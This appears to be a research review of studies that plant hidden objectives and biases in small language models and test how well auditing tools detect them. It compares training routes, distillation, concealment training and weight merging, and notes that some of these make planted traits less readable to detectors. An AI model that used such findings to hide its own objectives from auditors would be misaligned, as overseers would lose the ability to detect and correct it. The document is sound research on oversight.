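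Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* had already reported that activation oracles could extract the secret word from a model trained on a guessing game. Szablewski and colleagues made the task harder. They ran each planted model and its ancestor on 20 prompts unrelated to the trait, gave the oracle the differences in activations, and asked ten general questions about them. An investigator who did not know the trait read 250 of the oracle's descriptions at a time and guessed it. The score is the share of these guesses that two judges accepted, one checking only for the right topic and the other for the specific trait. For steering, a similar investigator compared steered and unsteered replies, and a grader rated its guess from 1 to 5.

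The logit lens needs no investigator. The researchers averaged the activation difference over 10,000 conversations at each of 35 token positions, the last three of the request and the first 32 of the reply. They turned each average $\bar\delta_{\ell,j}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $j$ into probabilities over the vocabulary and added up the share that went to relevant words:

$$\text{score}_\ell = \frac{1}{35}\sum_{j=1}^{35}\sum_{v \in R_j}\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\bar\delta_{\ell,j}\big)_v$$

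$R_j$ is the set of tokens, among the 100 most probable at position $j$, that a judge who knows the trait considers related to it. Because the judge is unblinded, this test is more lenient than the other two. The table gives each OLMo model's highest score, in percent, among the three layers the researchers examined.

| Training | Cake beliefs | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 0.20 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
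| Preference pairs, alone | 0.07 | 0.88 | 20.8 |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 0.03 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| Demonstrations, alone | 0.04 | 0.09 | 68.7 |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 0.01 | 0.10 | 16.2 |
| Documents, alone | 2.4 | 0.04 | excluded |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1 | 0.12 | excluded |

Training on documents did not consistently make hidden objectives easier to read than training on demonstrations did. For the cake beliefs, the document-trained models scored more than forty times as high as the demonstration-trained ones, even though they showed the beliefs less often. For Italian food, both kinds of model had negligible scores, with practically no difference between them. A model trained on demonstrations had the highest score in the table.

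Even the cake result is uncertain, because a score of 2 percent is small and many of the study's logit-lens scores were not above the noise floor. The researchers estimated this floor by having the judge for one trait score models with a different trait, such as checking the submarine models for cake words. Most of the Italian-food scores come from the middle layer, where the researchers found no signal above the floor for that trait.

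The October version adds the Jacobian lens, which gives the same results as the logit lens at the last layer because there are no later layers to correct for. The high scores of the document-trained cake models and the demonstration-trained submarine models both come from the last layer, so the Jacobian lens repeats them and doesn't favor one route any more consistently than the logit lens does.

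With oracles and steering, the ranking of the training methods also changed from trait to trait. In the July version, the researchers compared the most and least readable models for each trait, leaving out scores below the noise floor. The highest score was 1.2 to 20.4 times the lowest, depending on the trait and the tool. Behavior strength hardly varied within a trait, so it cannot explain a twentyfold difference.

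Integrated training gave the most consistently low scores. In the July results, the integrated model had the lowest or second-lowest score for every trait with both oracles and steering, in OLMo and in Gemma. The logit lens results fit this pattern for submarines, where the integrated model scored 3.4 percent and the others between 9.5 and 68.7 percent. They don't fit it for Italian food, but there the integrated model's high score comes from the uninformative middle layer. The October abstract qualifies the conclusion, stating that integrated training "often" yields less readable models.

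This matters more for real audits than the contrast between documents and demonstrations. An accidental goal in a commercial model would arise during ordinary training, but both routes add a separate stage that a detector can pick up. The integrated models probably have lower scores because the altered pairs are a small part of a varied dataset, although the researchers didn't isolate the cause.

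The July version also reported results for sparse autoencoders, then one of Szablewski and colleagues' four methods. The team later removed them from the main results because the noise floor left almost no usable signal. Each model's score was the fraction of active features related to the trait. On general prompts, only one of twelve Gemma models exceeded the floor, a submarine model trained on mixed demonstrations, and only narrowly (0.062 against 0.057). The best Italian-food model, which was trained on documents, fell just short of its own floor.

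The autoencoder worked better on prompts about the trait's subject. On military prompts, all five submarine models in the test exceeded the floor. An auditor who already suspects a problem with a model's military answers might therefore find the submarine trait, but would need another tool to arrive at that suspicion.

### Other choices that changed the scores

A difference between two training methods means little if models trained by the same method differ just as much. Szablewski and colleagues varied several other choices while holding the trait and its strength roughly constant, and some had large effects.

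The most telling test changed the source of the conversations. For the original submarine models, the researchers took requests from an existing public dataset and had a language model rewrite the preferred replies to include submarines. They then trained five more models on requests and replies that a language model had written from scratch. The new models reached about the same behavior strength as the originals. With unmixed demonstrations, for example, it was 75.2 percent for the new model and 72.8 percent for the original. The new models were less readable with the logit lens and steering for every training method, but the margins varied widely, and the methods ranked differently by readability. The July version reports the same for activation oracles.

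Two models can therefore both learn from demonstrations, show the same trait equally often, and still get clearly different scores. The researchers did not identify which feature of the data caused the difference. The result counts against the general claim that demonstrations are harder to read than documents, because the difficulty depends on which demonstrations and documents are used.

Mixing in unrelated data had a less consistent effect. Minder and colleagues had found that adding one unrelated web page for every ten documents substantially weakened the trace in a model's activations. Szablewski and colleagues mixed unrelated and trait-related data in equal amounts. In the July results for activation oracles, mixing lowered readability in four comparisons and raised it in two. Logit lens scores showed a moderate tendency to fall, most clearly for the submarine demonstrations, where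 the score dropped from 68.7 to 16.2 percent.

Matching the models on behavior strength may explain part of the disagreement with the earlier study. Mixing makes a trait harder to learn, so a mixed model may need more training to reach the same strength. To plant the cake beliefs with preference pairs, for example, the researchers used 2,688 pairs alone but 13,504 in the mixed version. Half of the mixed pairs were unrelated, so the mixed model saw about two and a half times as many pairs about cakes. Minder and colleagues kept the number of documents fixed, so mixing could weaken the belief along with the trace. The newer study's mixed data are also flawed, because about 36 percent of the dataset that supplied the unrelated conversations consists of duplicates.

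The base model also affected the ranking of training methods. The July version compared OLMo and Gemma in four cases and found similar rankings in two (oracles on submarines and steering on Italian food) and substantially different rankings in the other two (oracles on Italian food and steering on submarines). A finding that a tool works better on document-trained models in one model family might therefore not hold in another.

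The order of the training data made little difference. The researchers trained each OLMo cake model three times with the data shuffled differently, and the scores varied much less among the three runs than among training methods. The differences between methods are therefore unlikely to be due to chance in a single run. However, most of the cake models were hard to read, so their scores had little room to vary. Repeating the test with the submarine models would be more convincing.

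Steering also worked much better at some layers than others: the middle layer for Italian food and the later layers for submarines. Szablewski and colleagues report the best layer for each model, which is reasonable for testing whether a trait can be read at all. But an auditor who doesn't know the trait can't choose the layer this way and would have to follow up leads from every layer, including false ones.

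Access to the ancestor checkpoint had the largest effect. In the submarine model trained on unmixed demonstrations, the logit lens assigned 68.7 percent of the probability to relevant words when applied to the difference in activations, but about 0.001 percent when applied to the planted model alone. Activation oracles also did worse without the comparison, and the pattern across training methods changed. For Italian food, their scores differed greatly between models with the comparison but were about the same without it, so most of the training method's effect on those scores depended on having the ancestor to subtract.

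An auditor might have a model closely related to the planted model, but not the earlier model it was trained from. To simulate this, the researchers compared each planted model with a separately trained copy that had been through ordinary preference training without the trait. Oracles and steering often gave roughly similar results when the copy replaced the earlier model, while the logit lens gave quite different ones.

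### Copying a behavior into another model

Two models can have the same strength and still behave differently. At 15 percent, one model might recommend risotto to everyone who asks for a quick dinner and otherwise show no preference, while another works an Italian dish into a small share of answers on every kind of food. Distillation provides a stricter match. A finished model, the teacher, answers a set of prompts, and another model, the student, trains on the answers. For a prompt $x$, the student's expected loss is

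$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log p_S(y \mid x)\big] = H\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \text{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to a reply. The first term on the right measures how varied the teacher's replies are, and training the student doesn't change it. The second measures how far the student's replies are from the teacher's, and it is zero only when the two give every reply the same probability. Training therefore pulls the student toward everything the teacher does on these prompts, including the way it phrases the trait and the occasions on which it leaves the trait out.

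Distillation also changes the kind of training data when the teacher learned from documents. The teacher acquired its beliefs about cake from invented articles, while its student trains only on conversations. If a detector responds to the behavior, teacher and student should get similar scores, but if it responds to traces of the documents, the student should score lower.

Szablewski and colleagues used every OLMo model to teach Gemma students and every Gemma model to teach OLMo students, except for the reruns and the models trained on regenerated data. Each teacher answered requests on its trait's subject. One student trained on these answers alone, and another also trained on an equal number of the teacher's answers to general requests. The researchers stopped training when a student's strength was within one standard error of its teacher's and its leakage was below 1.5 percent. For example,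 the OLMo model trained on unmixed cake documents showed the beliefs in 23.4 percent of replies on this test, and its two Gemma students showed them in 22.1 and 26.9 percent.

The students were often less readable than models trained by the standard post-hoc methods, which is good evidence that the behavior doesn't have to leave a readable trace. For example, a Gemma student can give the same bad baking advice as its teacher, about as often, and still be harder to read than a Gemma model trained directly on documents or demonstrations.

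The composition of the training data may explain this. In an unmixed set of demonstrations, every reply shows the trait. The researchers did not filter the teachers' answers, so when a teacher had a 12 percent preference for Italian food, only about one in eight of its student's training replies showed it, and the rest were ordinary food advice. The student has to learn when to recommend an Italian dish, so a constant shift toward Italian food reduces its training error less. Subtracting activations reveals that kind of shift most easily. This would fit Minder and colleagues' account of the trace as overfitting to uniform data, but nobody has tested it on these models.

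Removing documents can't explain most of the drop in readability, because only 15 of the 87 students in the reported results had a document-trained teacher. There were 96 students in total, but the researchers left out eight with document-trained submarine teachers and one that wrote incoherent text. Of the remaining students, 12 had teachers that were only prompted, and the rest had teachers trained on demonstrations, on preference pairs or with integrated training. When the teacher was trained on demonstrations, distillation replaces one set of demonstrations with another, so a lower score in those cases again shows how much readability depends on the particular transcripts.

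Each student differs from its teacher in base model as well as training route, which complicates the comparison because the choice between OLMo and Gemma itself affects readability. Comparing the student with a directly trained model on the same base avoids this problem but loses the close match in behavior, since that model was not the student's teacher. Distilling each model into a fresh copy of its own base would keep both the base model and the behavior matched. Some students were also trained on fewer than 500 replies, so they may match how often the teacher shows the trait without having copied all of its other habits.

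The 12 students of prompted teachers show that distillation does not always hide a trait. A prompted teacher is an ordinary model given an instruction, such as to work submarines into answers about war. The researchers removed the instruction from the training data, so the student trained only on the request and the reply. Activation oracles did especially well on these students compared with students of trained teachers. They also did very well on the prompted teachers, using the difference between activations with and without the instruction.

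AuditBench's demonstrations also came from a prompted model. If prompted teachers tend to produce readable students, AuditBench's demonstration-trained models may be easier to read than models that acquired the same habits in another way. The small models give only weak support for this. Prompted teachers often overapplied their instructions, showing the trait in 1.5 to 12.5 percent of replies to unrelated prompts. The instruction for OLMo's cake beliefs is several hundred words long, and much of it tells the model not to mention baking unless asked. Some of the students also showed the trait on unrelated prompts, and an investigator could identify the trait in some of them from ordinary replies, so their high oracle scores don't necessarily reflect anything special about their activations.

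### What equal strength does not control

Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that models with equal behavior strength on relevant prompts still differ slightly in leakage and in the black-box check. Distillation reduces this problem for the students but not for the directly trained models, on which the comparison of documents and demonstrations depends. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues found that the directly trained models also differ in how much training damaged their other abilities.

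The study also provides little evidence about the effect of strength. The strongest trait, submarines, was generally more readable than the weaker ones, but it also has a distinctive vocabulary that a word-based tool can easily pick up. To separate the effect of strength from that of the trait itself, the researchers propose training each trait at several strengths. This would also show whether the choice of training route matters more when a trait is weak, which their data can't show.

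None of the three traits is a goal, and none is harmful. The researchers point out that a one-billion-parameter model is probably too small to pursue an objective in varying ways or to deceive anyone about it. None of the seven methods includes concealment training, so the models had not learned to deny their traits. The results therefore concern how visible a trait is in a model's activations, not how well a model can hide one. In AuditBench, white-box tools gave no advantage after concealment training with KTO. The experiments on small models don't show whether that would hold if the behaviors were equally strong.

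The integrated method covers only the last stage of OLMo's training that the researchers changed. They expect a trait planted earlier, during pretraining or the first round of chat training, to be harder to detect because more of the later training would build on it. Since documents resemble pretraining data, the fairest test of training on documents would mix them into pretraining, in the same small proportion as the altered preference pairs in this study. Every document-trained model in the collection instead received its documents after its chat training was complete.

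## Side effects of training that change detector scores

A detector may respond to the planted objective, to traces of the data used to plant it, or to damage from training. Training can leave a model less knowledgeable, worse at conversation or odd in its reasoning. If PRISM-4 gives a garbled answer when an auditor asks it to explain its advice on sanctions, the audit could fail even though the model's preference for Russia is strong. If the model instead recites its training documents in answer to unrelated questions, almost any auditor would succeed.

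The effect of damage to the model on detector scores is hard to separate from the effect of the training route, because documents and demonstrations tend to harm models in different ways. But the harm also depends on the loss function, the learning rate and any unrelated data in the mix, all of which researchers can change while keeping the same route. If a gap in scores between the routes disappeared once the models were equally intact, more careful training would have been enough to remove it.

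### Five measures of a planted model

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues argue that researchers usually check whether the behavior took hold and little else. They compare each planted model with its base model on five measures:

| Measure | Test |
|---|---|
| Behavior | How often the model shows the planted behavior when the trigger is present, and how often when it is absent |
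| Knowledge | Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects |
| Chat quality | A language model's grades for replies to MT-Bench, a set of 80 varied requests |
| Naturalness of reasoning | How well a language model can tell the planted model's solutions to math problems from the base model's |
| Naturalness of activations | How few words related to the planted behavior appear when researchers decode the average activation difference on unrelated text |

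They convert the last four results to a scale on which 1 means indistinguishable from the base model. If the judge of the math solutions is right in a fraction $d$ of cases, for example, the score is

$$\text{naturalness of reasoning} = \min\big(2(1-d),\, 1\big)$$

A judge who can only guess is right half the time, which gives a score of 1, while one who is right three quarters of the time gives a score of 0.5.

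Unlike the other measures, the activation measure is itself a detector, a short version of the activation-difference method. A low score means this detector succeeded, so the score can't independently explain why similar detectors succeed.

### Nineteen small models with matched behavior

Wang and colleagues applied these measures to 19 of the OLMo models that Szablewski and colleagues had trained to show their traits at similar strength. Every directly trained model had passed the original study's check for basic coherence, but the new tests were stricter. Each cell gives results for the cake beliefs, Italian food and submarines, in that order. The analysis did not include the submarine models trained on documents.

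| Training | Chat quality | Reasoning correctly attributed (%) | Decoded words related to the trait (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 50 | 0 |
| Preference pairs, alone | 5.3 / 5.2 / 5.2 | 48 / 56 / 49 | 0.1 / 5.5 / 0 |
| Demonstrations, alone | 5.1 / 4.6 / 4.6 | 56 / 55 / 55 | 0 / 0.2 / 3.1 |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 3.9 / 3.8 / 4.2 | 58 / 60 / 57 | 0 / 0 / 0.2 |
| Documents, alone | 5.2 / 4.8 / – | 50 / 53 / – | 22.5 / 4.6 / – |
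| Documents, mixed | 5.2 / 3.7 / – | 54 / 58 / – | 25.2 / 0.3 / – |

Training on demonstrations mixed with ordinary chat data reduced the models' chat quality by 22 to 29 percent and made their reasoning easier to recognize. Training on documents about cakes barely reduced chat quality but left a readable trace in the activations.

Documents about Italian food left a weaker trace in activations than preference pairs did, and the version mixed with unrelated data had the lowest chat quality of all 19 models. The table therefore doesn't support a general rule that demonstrations lower chat quality and documents leave traces in activations. Szablewski and colleagues also used different unrelated data, mixing web pages into the documents and a chat dataset with many duplicates into everything else. Duplicates alone probably don't explain the drop in chat quality, because the models trained on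 mixed preference pairs used the same chat dataset and scored between 4.6 and 5.4.

Wang and colleagues repeated the audits with activation oracles and the logit lens, and tested whether damage predicted the results. They subtracted the average for each trait from each measure, ranked the models, and correlated the ranks. When they applied the logit lens to the planted model alone, its success correlated with knowledge (0.76), chat quality (0.61) and natural reasoning (0.58). The logit lens therefore tended to work better on less damaged models, the opposite of what one would expect if detectors mainly picked up damage.

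A correlation over 19 models is imprecise. The 95 percent intervals are 0.39 to 0.92 for knowledge, 0.13 to 0.85 for chat quality and 0.09 to 0.84 for reasoning, so the relationships are probably positive but could be weak or very strong. The models also provide less information than 19 independent cases would, because they share one base model, three traits and much of their training data. Wang and colleagues advise caution for similar reasons.

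The result also holds for only one way of using one tool. When the logit lens was applied to the difference between the planted model and its ancestor, its success had almost no correlation with knowledge (0.16) or chat quality (0.01). The correlations for activation oracles were slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero.

Most of the pattern comes from the difference between models trained on preference pairs with DPO and models trained on documents or demonstrations with ordinary supervised training. The DPO models ranked higher on knowledge, chat quality and logit-lens success. Among the submarine models, the lens assigned relevant words a total probability of 0.07 to 0.09 percent after DPO and 0.02 percent after demonstrations, with little variation within either group. DPO may preserve a model's abilities, which then make the lens work better, or it may affect abilities and readability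 separately. Comparing the 19 models doesn't distinguish these explanations, and it reveals little about how documents compare with demonstrations, because both are in the same group.

The words the lens finds are also doubtful evidence. In the submarine models, the judge accepted "/sub", "rail" and "defenders" as relevant. Running the lens on the original OLMo would show how many such words appear in a model with no fixation on submarines.

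### Retraining models to follow the same rule

A better test keeps the planted behavior the same and varies the damage from training. Wang and colleagues did this with Pando, a public collection of small Gemma models that decide whether to recommend buying a car. Each model follows a hidden decision tree of one to four levels. One of the simplest rules is to answer yes for any car from 2010 or earlier.

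Pando used supervised training on 100,000 examples, each with a bare "yes" or "no" as the answer. The 80 released models that Wang and colleagues tested kept 86 percent of Gemma's chat quality, but their reasoning scored only 0.47 for naturalness. When asked to explain a decision, one model gave no reason. Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 with DPO until each followed its original rule at least 95 percent of the time on new cars. The retrained models kept 92 to 95 percent of the chat quality, depending on the depth of the decision tree, and their reasoning scored 0.84 to 0.93 for naturalness.

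The team audited both versions with nine methods. In most of them, a language model read ten of the planted model's decisions along with a tool's output, then wrote the rule it inferred. Another model applied that rule to 90 new cars, and the share of correct predictions was the tool's score. Five attempts on one model scored from 0.47 to 0.87. Because scores varied this much, the researchers ran each audit five times and averaged the middle three scores.

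They then tested whether the models that had recovered most were also the ones whose audits had improved most:

$$\Delta a_i = \alpha_{\text{depth}(i)} + \sum_{k} \beta_k\, \Delta s_{ik} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\Delta a_i$ is the change in a tool's score on model $i$, $\Delta s_{ik}$ is the change in the model's score on measure $k$ (knowledge, chat quality, reasoning or activations), and $\alpha$ adjusts for tree depth. The changes $\Delta s_{ik}$ explained 25 percent of the variation in the logit lens's improvement beyond what depth explained. Gains in knowledge and chat quality were both associated with better audits. Attribution graphs, which trace how features inside the network lead to an answer, showed a weaker relationship that depended on a single model. No other method showed a relationship that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

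One model followed a rule that depended mostly on the car's brand, and it usually rejected BMWs. When it did, the average logit-lens rank of "BMW" was about 23 in the released version and about 8 in the retrained one. The auditor scored 0.56 on the released version, where it usually inferred a rule about price alone, and about 0.76 on the retrained version, where it usually included the brand.

Such correlations can easily mislead, as an earlier step in the analysis shows. Among the released models, those with more knowledge and better chat quality were easier to audit with almost every tool. But they were also easier for an auditor that had only the ten decisions and never interacted with the model, so the model's abilities could not have helped it. The cause was the complexity of the rules. A simple rule is easier to guess and does less harm to the model when researchers plant it. Once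 Wang and colleagues adjusted for complexity, the correlations disappeared.

Comparing two versions of the same rule removes much of this problem, but perhaps not all of it. If a rule is so simple that every audit succeeds, the score cannot improve, and the original training probably did little damage to repair. Complex rules leave more room for the score to improve and more damage to repair, so complexity could still link the two changes, even among trees of equal depth. The experiment also involves no documents, though it does show that the loss function can change what a detector recovers when the behavior stays the same.

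### Biased medical advice

The third set of models had more realistic behaviors. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. They used supervised training or DPO, with or without ordinary chat data.

DPO preserved more of the model's medical accuracy for all three biases, by 10 to 17 points on a scale where the original model scores 100. But the DPO loss needed an added term from supervised training. Without it, the models meant to learn the racial bias gave no usable answer about 70 percent of the time.

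Mixing in chat data made the models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models copied the style of that data. With one dataset, 11.1 percent of their math solutions contained bullet points, compared with 1.5 percent for the original Llama. Models trained only on the chat data, with no medical bias, were about as easy to recognize as those trained on both. An auditor who compared replies could therefore report a formatting change unrelated to the planted bias. AuditBench's demonstration-trained models might have a similar problem, since half of their transcripts were ordinary conversations in which a Claude model wrote the replies.

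An automated auditor investigated the 163 models that had learned their bias well enough. It was told that a model might be biased, saw ten of the model's answers, and could then ask its own questions. It found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. The models' written reasoning largely explains this order. Among answers that followed the bias, the reasoning openly relied on the patient's race in 79 percent of cases, sex in 44 percent and age in 9 percent.

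Damage was a much poorer predictor of the auditor's scores. Of the 60 correlations between measures of damage and those scores, only one remained significant after correction for multiple tests, which is close to what chance would produce. In that one, better chat quality went with worse audits of the gender bias.

The evidence is stronger for the auditor's raw material, meaning the models' written reasoning and the words that the Jacobian lens found. Of 30 correlations, 8 survived, but their signs differed. Models that had kept more of their abilities revealed more if they had the racial bias, but less if they had the gender or age bias. The researchers' claim that a model's condition predicts how much a tool will find therefore holds only in a limited sense, because an auditor wouldn't know in advance whether to expect more or less.

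### Merging the weights back toward the base model

Wang and colleagues propose to repair planted models by averaging their weights with those of the base model:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = (1-q)\,W_{\text{base}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}, \qquad 0 \leq q \leq 1$$

If a weight is 0.20 in the base model and 0.30 after planting, then $q = 0.8$ gives a merged weight of $0.2 \times 0.20 + 0.8 \times 0.30 = 0.28$, which keeps 80 percent of the change. With a low-rank adapter, the planted weights are $W_{\text{base}} + BA$ and the merged weights simplify to $W_{\text{base}} + q\,BA$, so researchers only have to multiply the adapter's update $BA$ by $q$.

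Merging relies on the damage fading faster than the behavior. In one model with the age bias, the behavior was as frequent at $q = 0.8$ as before merging, and it fell below the researchers' threshold only at 0.6 or less. Over the whole range of $q$ they tried, medical accuracy rose from 82 to 97 percent of the original model's. For every bias, merged models had the highest average over the five measures of condition, which here include medical accuracy. The gains were small because DPO alone had done little damage. The average rose from 0.958 to 0.970 for the age bias and by 0.005 or less for the other two.

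Merging may affect readable traces less than abilities. It shrinks every part of the weight change by the same factor, so the parts keep their directions and relative sizes. The stable rank, which the developers of rank truncation linked to their method's success, doesn't change. A detector that rescales the difference before decoding it might therefore work nearly as well on a merged model. Wang and colleagues merged only DPO models whose activations already looked natural, so they did not test whether merging hides the trace that documents leave.

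### Leaked documents and broken reasoning

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal note from June 2026 on two to three weeks of exploratory work, is more critical of published model organisms. The team tested AuditBench models, models trained to play characters, and models trained on harmful advice. They measured the models' knowledge, instruction-following, excessive refusals, ability to predict ordinary web text, and how coherent their preferences are when they choose between many pairs of options.

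Almost every planted model had much less coherent preferences than its base model. Most did well on the knowledge test, but instruction-following dropped considerably, and no model stayed close to its base model across the full set of tests. The note treats AuditBench as a document-trained collection and doesn't compare the two routes. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* later found a similar loss of decisive preferences in document-trained AuditBench models.

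The team's most relevant finding for detection is that AuditBench models recite their training documents. The team collected 18,584 completions from document-trained Qwen models without telling the models that they were PRISM-4, and 15.2 percent mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus. For example, the flattery model answered a question about what inspired an author to write a book by citing PRISM-4's tendency to offer personalized praise. In a sample of 300 such leaks, 41 percent had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also stated the planted behavior as a fact. By these figures, roughly 3 in 100 completions revealed the behavior when the prompt had nothing to do with it, so an auditor could find it by reading enough unrelated text.

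Arcadia Alignment also found that the Defer-To-Users version of Qwen, a model that normally reasons before answering, used its reasoning format correctly only 56 percent of the time, down from 100 percent. One of AuditBench's developers replied that their main results came from Llama and that they had trained the Qwen models in a new format without reasoning, which probably explains the failure. Another commenter thought the loss of coherent preferences might be real but found the rest of the evidence weak. For example, they argued that predicting web text is a poor test of a chat model and that a model trained to play an unusual character could be expected to follow instructions less precisely. The commenter agreed that the planted quirks were more conspicuous than they should be for testing auditors.

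Sheshadri and colleagues checked AuditBench themselves. The scan that exposed the faulty KTO data also flagged other unintended behaviors, but these appeared in less than 1 percent of about 17,000 new samples. After correcting the data, they tested three of the retrained Llama models on four instruction-following benchmarks, and the models kept 95.4 percent of the original performance on average.

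This result is much milder than the informal note's, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different models and different tests. Comparing the retrained models with the original Llama also showed some lasting side effects. The retrained models sometimes invented facts, such as the number of parameters in PRISM-4, wandered off topic, or used inappropriate words. All three were trained on documents and then with KTO, so the comparison doesn't show whether demonstration-trained models are affected more or less.

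### The direction of the bias

Damage from training can raise one detector's score and lower another's on the same model. If the model recites its training documents, this helps any method that collects free text, such as raw text completion or perplexity differencing, but it may hinder an auditor trying to tell whether the model acts on what it recites. A model that has lost the ability to explain itself is harder to question, but its activations may still contain a strong trace of the hidden objective. Odd formatting and invented facts add to the differences found when comparing replies, and many of these differences will be irrelevant.

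The errors may also affect the two routes in opposite directions. In AuditBench, leakage probably raises the scores of document-trained models, especially with scaffolded text completion, where they led demonstration-trained models by about 53 points. If mixed-in chat data also lowers the scores of demonstration-trained models, repairing both kinds of model would narrow the gap. The evidence for leakage is stronger, although it comes from Qwen and the 53-point gap comes from Llama. The evidence on chat data is indirect, because the strongest correlations with damage separated DPO from supervised training, and AuditBench used supervised training for both routes.

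## How to tell whether a score reflects the goal or the route

A detector that finds the planted objective in 80 percent of document-trained models may be responding to the objective or to the documents used to plant it. The score alone can't show which, so researchers need comparisons in which the two explanations predict different results.

### Traits and methods

Psychologists have a similar problem with personality tests, because a person's score on an honesty questionnaire also depends on how they tend to answer questionnaires. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a solution that psychologists still use. They treated every test as a trait combined with a method and compared how much each contributes to the score.

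One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, although these are different traits. The courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Much of what the ratings measured must have had little to do with courtesy in particular, and was perhaps how much the other children liked the child being rated.

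Campbell and Fiske's most demanding requirement is that a measure should correlate more strongly with other measures of the same trait than with measures of different traits that use the same method. Checking this takes at least two traits and two methods. With only one method, a high correlation between tests of two traits could mean either that the traits are alike or that the method affects both scores. They found that tests of individual differences usually did not meet this requirement.

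A planted model combines an objective with a route in much the same way. The test compares a detector's output for the document-trained Secret Loyalty model, such as a list of words or a description, with its output for three other models.

| Compared with | What the two models share | What a close match would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Secret Loyalty, trained on demonstrations | Objective | The detector responds to the objective |
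| Flattery, trained on documents | Route | The detector responds to the documents |
| Flattery, trained on demonstrations | Neither | The detector says much the same about every model |

A detector of objectives should score the first row as the closest match. In one example of failure, contrastive decoding recovered the same invented person, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, from models trained on unrelated subjects.

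Researchers can do something similar with success rates. Each AuditBench tool has fourteen success rates on document-trained models, one for each behavior, and fourteen on demonstration-trained ones. If the behavior mostly determines how easy an audit is, a tool's two sets of rates should correlate. If the rates of two different tools on document-trained models correlate more closely than either tool's rates do across the two routes, the documents are probably influencing both tools' results. Sheshadri and colleagues publish results for every model and tool, so anyone could calculate these correlations.

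Whether evidence about the route counts as an error depends on the audit's purpose. Campbell and Fiske observed that one tester's unwanted response habit may be the trait another tester wants to measure. Similarly, a recovered training document is a success for someone investigating what data a company used, and a problem only for someone trying to identify the model's objective.

### The parts of a score

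A simple equation separates the influences on a detector's score. Let $S_{dor}$ be the score of detector $d$ on a model with objective $o$, planted by route $r$:

$$S_{dor} = \mu_d + O_{do} + \beta_d\, b_{or} + R_{dr} + I_{dor} + \varepsilon_{dor}$$

Here $\mu_d$ is the detector's baseline, and $O_{do}$ is how much easier or harder than usual this objective is for it to detect. The behavior strength is $b_{or}$, and $\beta_d$ is how much the detector's score rises as strength increases. $R_{dr}$ is the route's effect regardless of objective, and $I_{dor}$ is the interaction, the route's additional effect for this particular objective. The last term is chance, including random variation in the audit and the training run.

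For two models with the same objective and the same strength, most of the terms cancel:

$$S_{d,o,\text{doc}} - S_{d,o,\text{demo}} = (R_{d,\text{doc}} - R_{d,\text{demo}}) + (I_{d,o,\text{doc}} - I_{d,o,\text{demo}}) + \text{chance}$$

The first bracket is the route effect averaged over objectives, and the second is how far the effect for this objective departs from that average. A large interaction can make the average misleading. If training on documents raised a detector's score by 20 points for one objective and lowered it by 20 for another, the average effect would be zero even though the route mattered in both cases.

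The published studies differ in which terms they can estimate.

| Study | Design | What it can estimate | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | One model trained by both routes | Success on that model | Any of the terms |
| Minder and colleagues | 33 models, with no objective planted by both routes | Average score for each type of model | Objective and route |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 behaviors, each planted by both routes | Differences between behaviors, and the average gap between routes | Route and strength; interaction and luck in training |
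| Szablewski and colleagues | Three traits, seven training methods, similar strength | Route and interaction for those traits | Route and the particular dataset |
| Wang and colleagues | 80 car-buying rules, each planted with two loss functions | The effect of retraining with another loss | Anything about documents |

AuditBench repeats each audit sixteen times, which reduces the effect of chance in the audit but not in the training. The SFT and KTO versions of a model aren't separate runs of the training that planted the behavior, because both add concealment to the same planted adapter. If one behavior were unusually easy to find in the model trained on documents, the cause could be an interaction between the training method and the behavior, or chance in a single training run. Szablewski and colleagues repeated the training of their cake models, and the results varied much less between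 repetitions than between training methods.

Their results also suggest that the interaction is large, since the ranking of training methods changed from trait to trait. Replacing the conversations used to plant the submarine trait also changed the scores, although the method stayed the same. So $R$ describes a particular recipe for making documents or demonstrations. An estimate of $R$ from AuditBench's fictional evaluation reports might not apply to a collection of news articles.

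### Two gaps in AuditBench

AuditBench did not match the models on strength, but comparing two detectors on the same models removes part of that problem. With scaffolded text completion, the success rate was 58.0 percent overall. On document-trained models it was 86.6 percent with SFT concealment and 82.6 percent with KTO, an average of 84.6. The two routes have equal numbers of models, so the average on demonstration-trained models must be

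$$2 \times 58.0 - 84.6 = 31.4$$

That leaves a gap of 53.2 points between the routes.

For the default investigator, the gap was about 6 points with SFT concealment. Sheshadri and colleagues show the default investigator's KTO rates only in a chart, but their other figures limit how large its overall gap can be. On demonstration-trained models with KTO, the average over tools was 22.2 percent and no tool beat the default investigator by more than 2.1 points, so the default investigator must have scored at least about 21.7 percent. Since its overall rate was 35.5 percent, its gap across all 56 models is at most about 16 points.

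| Success rate (%) | Document-trained | Demonstration-trained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 84.6 | 31.4 | 53 |
| Default investigator | at most 43 | at least 28 | at most 16 |
| Gain from the tool | at least 41 | at most 4 | at least 37 |

By itself, the 53-point gap could mean that document-trained models are easier to audit by any method, for example because they show their behavior more often. The default investigator's gap gives an estimate of that general advantage, because it audited the same models. Write $G$ for a detector's gap, $\Delta R$ for the difference in its route term and $\Delta b$ for the average difference in behavior strength. Averaged over the behaviors, with chance and interactions left out,

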